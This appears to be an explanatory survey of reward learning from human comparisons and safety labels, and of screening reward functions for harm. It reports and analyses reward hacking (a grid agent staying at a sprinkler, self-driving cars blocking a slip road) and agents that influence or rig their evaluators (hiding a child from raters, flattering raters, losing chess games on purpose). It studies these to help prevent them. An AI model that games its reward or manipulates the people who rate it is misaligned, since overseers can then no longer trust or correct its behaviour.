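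The most valuable type of question varied with the task. In navigation, removing the questions about disagreement hurt performance, while removing any other single type did not. In the racing game, removing the low-reward questions hurt most, because the car seldom leaves the road unless the search is designed to find such cases. A designer who drops one type to save labelling time may therefore miss harmful behaviour that those questions would have revealed.

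The agent does not visit unsafe states while it learns the reward function, but it may do so earlier, when the designers collect data for the predictive model. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model can serve many tasks, so this data collection need not be repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random exploration. Only these kinds of data would be acceptable for a car driving among pedestrians. However, safe demonstrations contain no accidents, so a model trained only on them may predict accidents badly.

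### Repairing a reward function where agents exploit it

ReQueST learns the whole reward function from labels. Designers can often write down a rough reward function themselves, and it may be wrong in only a few places. The rough version is a proxy reward function, which the agent optimizes in place of the true one. An agent that earns high proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not want is engaged in what researchers call reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose to fix such proxies with Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which adds a learned correction g:

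repaired reward = proxy reward + g

Each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward function. People compare its trajectories with those of a reference agent, which might follow simple rules or imitate past decisions. If people prefer the reference trajectory even though the proxy gives it less reward, the comparison reveals a fault in the proxy. A neural network then learns g from all the comparisons so far.

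A comparison alone does not determine which of the two rewards to change. Suppose the proxy gives a bad trajectory 10 and the reference trajectory 4, and a person prefers the reference. To give the reference a lead of 2, the correction could raise the reference trajectory by 8, lower the bad one by 8, or do some of each. PBRR steers this choice by adding two penalties to the usual measure of fit:

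fit to the comparisons + λ₁·(average of g² over both trajectories, where proxy and person agree) + λ₂·(average of g² over the preferred trajectory, where they disagree)

The learner minimizes this total, whose first term measures how badly the reward function fits. The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. The λ₂ penalty discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so the learner mostly lowers the bad one's, here from 10 to about 2. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

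Lowering the bad trajectory's reward leaves the rest of the proxy intact, so the next agent pursues whatever the proxy ranks second. Raising the reference trajectory's reward would teach the next agent to imitate the reference. This imitation occurred in a small grid world where the agent was supposed to water tomatoes and the reference agent watered only some of them. Without the two penalties, new agents following the learned reward went to the same few plants and never explored the rest.

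The team tested PBRR on four tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid world | Visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
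| Insulin dosing | Counts the cost of treatment | The agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdown continues when infections are low | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR beat every rival method on three tasks and matched the best rival on the traffic task. The rivals included learning a reward function from scratch and repairing the proxy without PBRR's penalties or its choice of comparisons. By the end, PBRR equalled or beat every rival on every task, and its agents outperformed the reference agents.

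However, the labels were simulated. At Bewley and Lecue's rate of 600 labels an hour, a person would need more than ten hours to label a single round of the pandemic task, and comparing two complete pandemic policies is harder than comparing two short drives. A designer would have to find out whether far fewer labels are enough.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, the best agent for the repaired reward function does at least as well as the reference agent by the true reward function. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons and that people judge a trajectory by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Because the guarantee is relative to the reference agent, it means very little when that agent is randomly initialized, although PBRR still matched or beat competing methods in that case.

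Repair can also stop too soon. The paper constructs a case in which the new agent outperforms the reference agent and the proxy ranks the two correctly, so no further correction follows, even though the proxy undervalues a still better option. If the reference agent is safe, this mainly reduces performance. For screening, the more useful property is that each round brings out the behaviour the current reward function favours most, since that is the behaviour through which a harmful reward function causes harm.

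### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as program code. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes the usual method, which is the same test loop as before. Developers train an agent on the code, observe its behaviour and have the language model revise the code. If they keep whichever version completes the task best, the loop screens out harmful reward functions only to the extent that their measure of success takes harm into account.

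The 2026 paper examines how good a reward function can be without the simulation. Its method, EARS, starts with a conversation between two language models, one playing the person with the goals and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, write each as a short program and guess its likely range. EARS then draws random feature totals from those ranges and treats them as imagined trajectories. One question might compare a low number of critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with a higher number under looser rules. The answers to such questions determine the weights, and the reward function is the weighted sum of the features. Some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, but comparing them can still show how much one feature should count relative to another.

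The team measured how closely the learned reward function's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched the ranking from a chosen target reward function, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. In one test, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals like one a careful person might write. For an insulin task with patient health as the target, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the whole reward function from the same description scored 0.27.

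The traffic results matter more for safety. One target rewarded only the average speed of all vehicles, and both methods scored at least 0.94 on it, whether they worked from the plausible description or a far more detailed one. The other target balanced speed against safe distances, and neither method scored above 0.27 with either description. In the PBRR experiments, average speed was the proxy that led self-driving cars to block the slip road. A high score means that a reward function matches its target, even if that target is harmful.

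Neither stage of EARS tests the result for dangerous behaviour, and the evaluation does not train an agent on the learned reward functions. All the answers came from a language model or a target reward function, so it is still unknown whether people can judge imagined trajectories sensibly. EARS does make later screening easier, because its reward functions have a few named features with one weight each. A designer can read them, limit the weights and then simulate the behaviour they favour.

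### Dangers the simulator leaves out

If a simulator contains only rooms without children, the household robot passes every test under R1, the candidate that ignores the child. Running more simulations of the same rooms would not reveal this flaw.

ReQueST reduces this problem by searching for unusual trajectories, but its search is also limited. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of movement by hand and let hypothetical trajectories jump from the start to any point on the map, including the trap. Ignoring physical constraints was essential to learning the task. In another experiment, a classifier trained on images of the digits 5 to 9 had to recognize 0 to 4. ReQueST could produce images of the missing digits because the team had trained its image generator on all ten. Designers cannot supply such training examples for a danger they do not know about.

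Permitting unrealistic trajectories in every environment would not solve the problem either. In the racing game, ReQueST worked best when it kept to trajectories that were possible under its model, partly because people would find the others hard to interpret. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that the method had worked only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics.

### Agents too weak to find the harm

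A harmful reward function can look safe because the test agent never discovers the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the tomato grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw no reward hacking when training started from a copy of the reference agent, but they did see it when training started from a randomly initialized agent. The proxy reward function was the same in both cases, so a designer who ran only the first test would have kept it.

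An agent's simulated behaviour can also depend on how long it trains. After PBRR had repaired the insulin reward function, agents that trained on it for longer than the repair process had allowed eventually got worse by the true reward function. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training did no harm. Bewley and Lecue saw a similar decline in two tasks when they stopped collecting answers after 100 trajectories and the agents continued to optimize the fixed reward function. The agents were performing well at the hundredth trajectory, so an inspection then would have missed the problem.

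Larger agents can also exploit faults that smaller ones miss. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents sometimes earned more proxy reward but less true reward. The test agent should therefore be at least as capable as the one the designer plans to use, start from several different points and train for longer. Even then, a test that finds no faults applies only to agents of about that capability. A later section discusses the argument that testing and fixing stop working for very capable agents.

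### Reward functions that fail a new agent

In many methods, an agent and its reward function are trained together. Comparisons of the agent's trajectories are used to update the reward function, and the agent then trains on the updated version. McKinney and colleagues examined what happens when a new agent trains from scratch on the finished reward function. They call it a relearning failure when the new agent does badly although the first one did well.

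McKinney and colleagues ran one test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons per reward function. They varied the first agent's total training during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million time steps. With more training, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward function did worse. Nearly all the comparisons showed skilled running at 8 million steps, while those at 1 million covered good and bad movement more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the heavily trained agent left the reward function with too little information about clumsy movement, which is how every new agent starts. A designer who chose the reward function whose first agent ran best would have picked the worst one for training new agents.

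A second experiment shows how such a gap can mislead new agents. It used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward favoured staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so people saw few trajectories from the outer room. The neural network still assigned rewards to the outer room, and some were high by accident. New agents sometimes pursued these false rewards and earned almost no true reward.

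Averaging five networks removed the failures in this grid, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first agent, which had developed alongside the reward function. If the networks' errors are independent and equally large, averaging five of them divides the typical error by √5, to about 45 percent of its original size, so a false reward is less likely to exceed the real ones. However, networks that learn from the same comparisons can share errors, which averaging does not reduce. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments were simple and that averaging may not work at larger scale. In a smaller grid, giving the first agent more training did not make new agents noticeably worse, so the HalfCheetah result does not hold everywhere.

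Designers can check for relearning failures by freezing the reward function and training several new agents on it. McKinney and colleagues trained five for each HalfCheetah reward function. Training an agent is already the most compute-intensive step in the loop, and this check repeats it several times. In a similar check, new agents with different random seeds learned reliably from the reward functions that PBRR had repaired. If the agent will work only in the environment where it trained, a designer can skip the check by deploying the first agent and discarding the reward function. However, the designer has then tested only the agent, not the reward function, and has to start again when the agent needs replacing.

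## Removing candidates with human comparisons and safety labels

A learner can also narrow the candidate set without a formula for the danger, by discarding candidates that contradict people's answers. This works when people see the danger and object to it. Otherwise, it discards the safe candidates, so in several methods people answer a separate question about safety.

### Cutting the set with each answer

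Xie and colleagues call their method Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting. The learner first samples some candidates from the current set, 16 neural networks in the experiments. It then looks for pairs of trajectories that these networks rank differently and shows them to a person in batches, normally of ten. Finally, it keeps only the candidates that agree with the answers. If the person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to ξ₀, a candidate θ stays in the set only if

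J_θ(ξ₁) − J_θ(ξ₀) ≥ 0

where J_θ(ξ) is the total reward that θ gives to trajectory ξ.

For the household robot's two weights, such a cut was a straight line. For the networks in the experiments, which have more than 130,000 parameters, it is a curved surface that nobody can draw, so the learner never works out the whole remaining set. Instead, it starts from the previous sixteen networks and searches for ones that fit the answers so far. It deletes any that fail an exact check and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that pass. A designer who wants to know which candidates remain can inspect only these sixteen samples.

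The learner measures disagreement about a pair of trajectories as 4·n₁·n₂/16², where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of networks on each side. The score is 0 when all sixteen agree and 1 when they split evenly. In most experiments, the learner requests a comparison of a pair only if the score is above 0.75, which requires at least five networks on the smaller side. This saves effort, because a comparison can't remove any candidate if they all agree with it.

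However, disagreement among the networks does not measure danger. If twelve networks favour a dangerous shortcut and four oppose it, the score is 0.75 and the learner skips the question. Meanwhile, the agent follows the average reward of all sixteen networks, which may well favour the shortcut. If every candidate favours the shortcut, the learner will never ask the question, whichever networks it samples.

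Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how many questions the method needs if every answer is correct and the set contains the true reward function. The limit grows with the complexity of the candidate set, but only logarithmically with the required accuracy. Cutting the share of wrongly predicted comparisons from 10 percent to 0.1 percent takes roughly three times as many questions, whereas with randomly chosen questions it would take about 100 times as many. The formula's constants are unspecified, so a designer can't use it to estimate how many questions a real system would need.

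For safety, the definition of accuracy matters more than the number of questions. The theorem limits the share of all comparisons that a candidate gets wrong. If one comparison in 2,000 involves a child, a candidate can get every one of those wrong and still have an error rate of 0.05 percent, which meets even the stricter target.

### One false answer in three

If candidates are removed for disagreeing with a single human answer, one false answer is enough to remove the true reward function. Xie and colleagues therefore count how many answers in each batch a candidate agrees with. The designer chooses γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that may be false. A candidate stays if it agrees with at least (1 − γ)·N, rounded down, of the batch's N answers.

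Suppose the household robot's time weight a is 1 and the candidates for b, the penalty for a close pass, are 0, 3, 20 and 50. The true value is 50, which makes the robot take the safe route in both the first room and the room with the long table. A person answers three questions from the learner, in which a close pass saves 2, 6 and 36 seconds. The person correctly picks the safe route in the first two but presses the wrong button in the third. The answers require b ≥ 2, b ≥ 6 and b ≤ 36.

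| Candidate b | Agrees at 2 seconds | Agrees at 6 seconds | Agrees at 36 seconds (false answer) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 20 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 50 (true) | yes | yes | no | 2 |

If the learner requires all three agreements, it removes the true reward function and keeps only b = 20, which endangers the child in the room with the long table. With γ = 1/3, the learner requires two agreements and keeps the true reward function, but also b = 3 and b = 20.

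The next batch can separate the remaining candidates because the learner selects questions on which they disagree. Suppose the close pass saves 10, 25 and 40 seconds in the three new questions, and the person answers each correctly. Then b = 3 agrees with none of the answers, b = 20 with one and b = 50 with all three, so only b = 50, the true reward function, remains. If the learner had kept repeating the first three questions, b = 20 would never have been removed, because it contradicts only one correct answer per batch.

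The guarantee requires the share of false answers to stay within γ in every batch, not just on average. If a person answers each question wrongly with probability 0.2, a batch of ten contains more than two false answers about 32 percent of the time. With γ = 0.2, a single such batch can delete the true reward function. At least one is practically certain over the 120 batches that the team planned for one of its noisy tasks.

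Larger batches help because their error rates vary less. With batches of 100 and γ = 0.4, the same person would almost never exceed the limit. But a larger γ also lets harmful candidates contradict more answers before the learner removes them.

### What the cuts achieved in simulation

In the experiments, computer programs took the place of people and ranked trajectories by a known reward function. The team then reversed a fixed share of the answers. The team compared the method with a standard learner that fits networks using the Bradley–Terry model. The scores below come from the known reward function, so higher is better.

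| Task (score when planning with the known reward) | Method | No false answers | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole (148.6) | Cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| | Bradley–Terry | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Two-legged walking (472.9) | Cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| | Bradley–Terry | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| Humanoid standing up (210.1) | Cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |
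| | Bradley–Terry | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |

Cutting holds up much better as false answers increase. It also did better on a four-legged robot that had to stand on its hind legs. With 20 percent false answers, Xie and colleagues report −76 for cutting and −101 for the standard learner, compared with −31 for planning with the known reward. Part of the advantage may come from averaging, since cutting used 16 networks and the standard learner used three. The team also set γ to the exact share of false answers, which a designer would not know. On the walking task, a γ of 0.3 worked about as well when 20 percent of the answers were false, but a γ of 0 did much worse.

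The team allowed more answers for the walking task when some were false, raising the number from 800 when all were correct to 1,200 when a fifth were false. At Bewley and Lecue's rate of 600 an hour, 1,200 answers take about two hours. None of the six tasks included a danger that the agent should avoid, so the results measure how well the method recovers a reward function, not how well it removes harmful ones.

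### When people accept the danger or miss it

A cut removes candidates that disagree with the answers, whether or not those candidates are harmful. Suppose a person in a hurry prefers the close pass in all of the first three questions. Strict cuts then leave only b = 0. If the learner requires just two agreements, it also keeps b = 3 but still removes the two largest penalties. Tolerance for mistakes can't help here because the false answers are not a minority.

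The same thing happens if the person would object to the danger but doesn't see it. Xing models this by writing the logarithm of the odds that a person picks one option over another as

log-odds = η + β·Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after careful study, β measures attention and η is a pull that does not depend on that difference, such as a habit of picking the option with the more striking feature. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0, the real difference has no effect on the answer.

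In the first room, the safe route is better by 44 under the true weights, although it takes six seconds longer. If the video hides the child completely, β is 0 and the person sees only the difference in time. Suppose this gives η = −6. The person then picks the safe route with probability 0.002, and the learner imposes b ≤ 6, which deletes the candidates b = 20 and b = 50. Other people shown the same video would give the same answer, so their agreement would make the wrong deletion look well supported.

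When people notice only a little of the danger, more answers can help, but the number needed rises steeply. Xing proves that finding out which of two options is better takes at least about 1/(β·Δ)² answers, apart from a factor that depends on the error rate the designer accepts. If attention falls to a tenth, the minimum rises a hundredfold. Low attention also undermines the choice of γ, because errors will cluster on the pairs where the danger is hard to see. In a batch of such pairs, nearly half the answers can be false even if people seldom err elsewhere.

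#### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can cause a Bradley–Terry learner to rank options in the wrong order, even when a majority answers each question correctly. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C and 88 percent prefer B to C, because the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank B above A, because B's large win over C raises its reward, while A's narrow wins suggest that A is only slightly better than C.

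If B is a route with a half-hidden danger, the learner now favours it over the safer A. Removing candidates that disagree with the majority answer would avoid this error, since all three majority answers match the true ranking. But the learner would first have to collect many answers to each question, because any single answer about A and B has a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

Real votes show a slight misfit of this kind. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. If one score per model explained the votes, the preferences would contain no cycles apart from chance. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation, against an average of 2.5 percent from chance alone. The misfit is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that missed details caused the pattern. Xing notes that it could also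 come from pooling different people and questions.

#### Timing the answers

Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. He reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore carried some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried almost none.

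This could help separate real ties from large differences that a person struggles to judge. It is less promising for a danger that the person never notices. The bars were in plain view and people knew what to look for, but someone who sees only that one route is faster will probably answer quickly and confidently. Telling people to look for danger is a more direct remedy.

### Asking about safety in a separate question

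Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), a method for language models published by Dai and colleagues in 2024, has people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, where an ordinary comparison combines them. People compare two replies on each quality and also label each reply safe or unsafe. The system learns a reward function from the helpfulness comparisons. From the harmfulness comparisons and safety labels, it learns a cost function, which gives higher numbers to more harmful replies. It then trains the language model to maximize reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

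A limit, unlike a penalty, can rule out a close pass no matter how much time it would save. Suppose the household robot's reward counts only seconds, its cost counts close passes, and the limit is an average of 0.01 close passes per trip. In the room with the long table, where the robot took the close pass under a penalty of 20, it must now take the 40-second route. But because the limit applies to an average, the robot may still choose a route with a 1 percent chance of a close pass.

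Asking about safety separately also helps people know where to look, which should raise β for safety. But they still can't see a child whom the video doesn't show. If they label a trajectory that passes close to that child as safe, the learned cost function will treat the close pass as harmless and the limit will have no effect.

### Learning how much an unsafe trajectory costs

Correct labels are not enough to enforce a limit on average cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that comparisons and safety labels determine the order of the costs but not their sizes. In many safety problems, a few trajectories are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle often ends up where it hits several more. If the learner underestimates these rare costs, it can approve behaviour whose true average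 cost exceeds the limit.

Suppose a car makes ten drives and the learner measures cost relative to the limit, so anything above 0 is unsafe. Nine drives cost −1 each and the tenth costs 20. The true average is 1.1, which is too high. The learner could rank all ten drives correctly and put each on the right side of 0, but give the bad drive a cost of only 3. It would then estimate an average of −0.6 and approve the car.

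Li and colleagues propose a "dead zone" as a remedy. The standard model treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, so the probability that a trajectory with estimated cost C is unsafe is 1/(1 + exp(−C)). A cost of 3, for example, gives a probability of 0.95. For trajectories that people labelled unsafe, the new method replaces C with C − δ. With δ = 10, the learner has to raise the cost to 13 to reach the same probability.

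| | Nine safe drives | One unsafe drive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | −1 each | 20 | 1.1 |
| Standard estimate | −1 each | 3 | −0.6 |
| Estimate with a dead zone of 10 | −1 each | 13 | 0.4 |

The new estimate correctly rejects the car. But if the unsafe drive had cost 3, the true average would have been −0.6, and the dead zone would have rejected an acceptable car. The labels are identical in both cases, so they can't determine the right δ. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe trajectories higher costs than standard training does, but not that those costs are closer to the true ones. To choose δ, a designer needs other evidence of how bad the worst cases are, such as accident records.

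A second change to the training adds a reward for spreading out the learner's cost estimates, because nearly equal costs give the agent little guidance on what to avoid. To reduce labelling work, the learner trains first on existing labels, and people provide new ones only while the agent is learning. Li and colleagues report that their method matched the true safety requirements more closely than competing methods did, and achieved better safety and reward.

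### Training the agent directly on safety labels

Errors in a learned reward function and a learned cost function can add up over a long task. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, avoid learning either. Their method, PreSa, learns the policy directly, which is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For each pair of short trajectory segments, people say which one does the task better and label each segment safe or unsafe. PreSa uses the safety labels to screen candidate policies rather than candidate reward functions.

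PreSa first trains a reference policy to imitate the recorded behaviour. It then scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy makes its actions:

score = β·Σ log(π(action) / π_ref(action))

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, the sum runs over the steps of the segment, and β is a fixed scale (not Xing's measure of attention). PreSa subtracts the average score of all segments from this score, then uses the same S-shaped formula as the Bradley–Terry model to convert the result into a probability that the segment is safe. For example, if β is 1 and the average score is 0, this probability is 0.95 when the new policy makes the segment's actions 19 times as likely as the reference policy does, and 0.05 when it makes them a nineteenth as likely.

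Training fits the policy to the task comparisons while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least δ. (This δ is a probability, not the width of a dead zone.) Training gives the safety labels more weight when the average is too low and reduces their weight again when it is high enough.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, using 10,000 pairs of segments, labeled from known rewards and costs. PreSa kept the average cost within the limit on 31 tasks. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks did so on only 11, with one more exactly at the limit, although it earned more reward on average. In SafetyGym, the largest group of tasks, PreSa's average cost was 1.23 times the limit over all 21 tasks, but below the limit over the ten shown in the main results.

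A much simpler method, which imitated only complete trajectories that the true cost function classed as safe, also stayed within the limit on 31 tasks. It used better information than PreSa, since it selected trajectories by their true costs. But plain imitation is a sensible first thing to try when a designer has many recorded trajectories with reliable labels.

#### Evidence from human labels

Gong and colleagues also collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. They asked about the task, safety and overall quality in separate runs so that one judgement would not influence another. Evaluators then rated the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced each one.

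| Training method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with separate questions | 87% | 83% |
| Overall comparisons only | 80% | 73% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

This supports asking about safety separately, but the evidence is limited. The evaluators rated ten drives per method across three rounds of training, so PreSa's lead over asking one overall question comes from only a few drives. PreSa also received more information, because each pair came with two safety labels as well as a comparison. About 15 percent of its drives were still unsafe, which is far too many for a real car.

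Wrong safety labels reduce the benefit. In four simulated tasks, the team randomly reversed some of the labels. With 20 percent reversed, the cost for a drone flying in a circle rose from 0.72 to 1.20 times the limit. With 30 percent reversed, the cost for a rolling ball rose from 0.09 to 1.49 times the limit. The other two tasks stayed within the limit. Missed dangers may do more damage than these random reversals, because they always label something unsafe as safe and tend to affect the same kinds of situation.

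### Whether safety always takes priority

A separate safety label does not by itself make safety override the task. Gong and colleagues define acceptable policies as those that give every segment its correct safety label with a probability of at least δ, but their training condition applies only to the average probability across segments. With δ = 0.95, a policy could label 96 percent of segments correctly with a probability of 0.99, always mislabel the other 4 percent, and still pass with an average of 0.9504. This example ignores the extra weights that PreSa uses when safe and unsafe segments are unequal in number.

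Safety errors therefore count heavily in training, but a policy can offset a few serious ones by doing well elsewhere. The weighted temporal logic formulas described earlier are stricter, because no choice of weights can rank a violation above a trajectory that satisfies the rule. PreSa has the advantage of not requiring anyone to write down the rule.

The designer can tighten the condition by raising δ. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the rolling ball's cost from 1.94 to 0.09 times the limit and the drone's from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit. At a δ of 0.85, the drone's cost was still 1.13 times the limit. These figures come from testing the trained agents, and without such tests a designer would not know which δ is high enough.

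Gong and colleagues also prove that the average safety score on a large set of labelled segments will be close to the average on new segments from the same source. They conclude that a policy that is safe on the data "will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed". The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it does not cover the trajectories the agent produces once deployed, which may differ from the recorded ones.

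### Why unsafe examples are still useful

Deleting comparisons in which the person preferred an unsafe segment can make the learned behavior less safe, even though it seems a natural step. Gong and colleagues removed all such pairs on eight tasks, including those in which both segments were unsafe. The average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. They conclude that the method "fails to learn safe behaviors" without these pairs.

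The individual tasks show two kinds of failure:

| Task | Reward, all pairs | Reward, filtered | Cost, all pairs | Cost, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 5.46 |
| Ball, circling | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 5.03 |
| Car, circling | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 3.23 |
| Car, running | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drone, running | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Drone, circling | 0.54 | −0.26 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
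| Four-legged robot, running | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 0.55 | 0.00 | 3.78 | 0.00 |

The filtering hurt the performance of all eight agents and made three of them dangerous. The other five were within the limit, but some hardly did the task at all. The four-legged robot that ran in circles became safe after the filtering, though it no longer earned any reward.

The dangerous cases probably arose because the deleted pairs contained information the agent needed, rather than because fewer comparisons were left. Fewer than a third of the segments in the two ball tasks were safe, so the filter must have removed many pairs, but PreSa kept both balls well within the limit with only 500 unfiltered pairs. If a car takes a corner too fast in both segments but stays on course in only one, the agent can still learn how to steer from the comparison. If the pair also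 carries its unsafe labels, the agent can learn to slow down as well.

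## Reward functions that favour influencing the person who answers

In the earlier examples, the video hid the child by accident, and people's answers taught the learner to ignore close passes. A robot that works while it is still learning can affect what people see, and it may score higher if they miss the child. Its best route through the first room scores −4 under the weights (1, 0) and −10 under (1, 20). If its designers score it by whichever weights it learns, keeping the child out of view raises its score by 6 points.

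A robot can't influence people's answers if they finish comparing a fixed set of recordings before it starts to train. The problem arises when an agent's actions shape the answers that determine its reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, suggest that this may be why language models flatter people. Unless developers take special measures, training on people's ratings can reward a model for persuading raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

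### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn and act at the same time. It defines a learning process as a rule that gives every reward function R a probability, P(R | h), given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations. The rule may be a Bayesian update or something as crude as "believe the first person you ask".

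In the running example, which uses the crude rule, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever reward function that parent names. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities. Otherwise it is riggable. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent merely discovers those facts. In symbols,

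P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. An environment fixes how the world responds to each action, including what each parent would answer. The agent's history matters only through the second factor, its beliefs about which environment it is in.

The child's rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child expects the parents to say:

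| What the child expects | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and each career is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50–50 | The same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Banker or doctor, 50–50 | Banker or doctor, 50–50 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

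When the child knows that the parents disagree, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. The child asks the mother and gets 10 points instead of 1.

With independent parents, the child can't shift the odds, but the choice of parent still decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If the environment alone determined the reward function, banker would be certain in this family, because asking the mother always gives that answer. By the same argument about the father, doctor would be certain too. Both can't be true, so the process is influenceable.

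### What the theorems guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's actions can't change the average of what it expects to believe later about the environment.

Riggable processes can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child knows the parents disagree, as in the last row, and asking the mother now loses 1 point under both reward functions.

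| | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point whichever reward function applies. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to the banker reward function and 9 points, while the father's leads to the doctor reward function and 1 point. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, someone could replace the candidates, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy does make it. So a designer can't conclude that a process is unriggable just because the best policy makes no such sacrifice with the present candidates.

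An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If we ignore draws, an agent that normally wins 60 percent of its games would average 0.6 points without the swap and close to 1 with it.

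The last theorem is a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that the set of environments is large enough. For the child with independent parents, one such process assigns these reward functions, where R_B is the banker reward function and R_D the doctor one:

- both parents would say banker: 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D
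- both would say doctor: 1.5·R_D − 0.5·R_B
- they would disagree: 0.5·R_B + 0.5·R_D

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and last reward functions is R_B, which is what the original rule gave.

This equivalence does little for safety, because two processes with the same expected reward function have the same best policies. A chess agent with the equivalent uninfluenceable process would still swap and lose on purpose. The construction can also introduce candidates that nobody has screened, such as 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D, which penalizes success as a doctor even though neither of the original candidates does.

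### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on. In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent learns whatever the original process would have concluded under that policy.

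They tested this in a small grid where an agent can act as a banker by collecting money or as a doctor by collecting a stethoscope. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent can visit either parent first. If it visits neither, it gives both reward functions equal weight. The default policy goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
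|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
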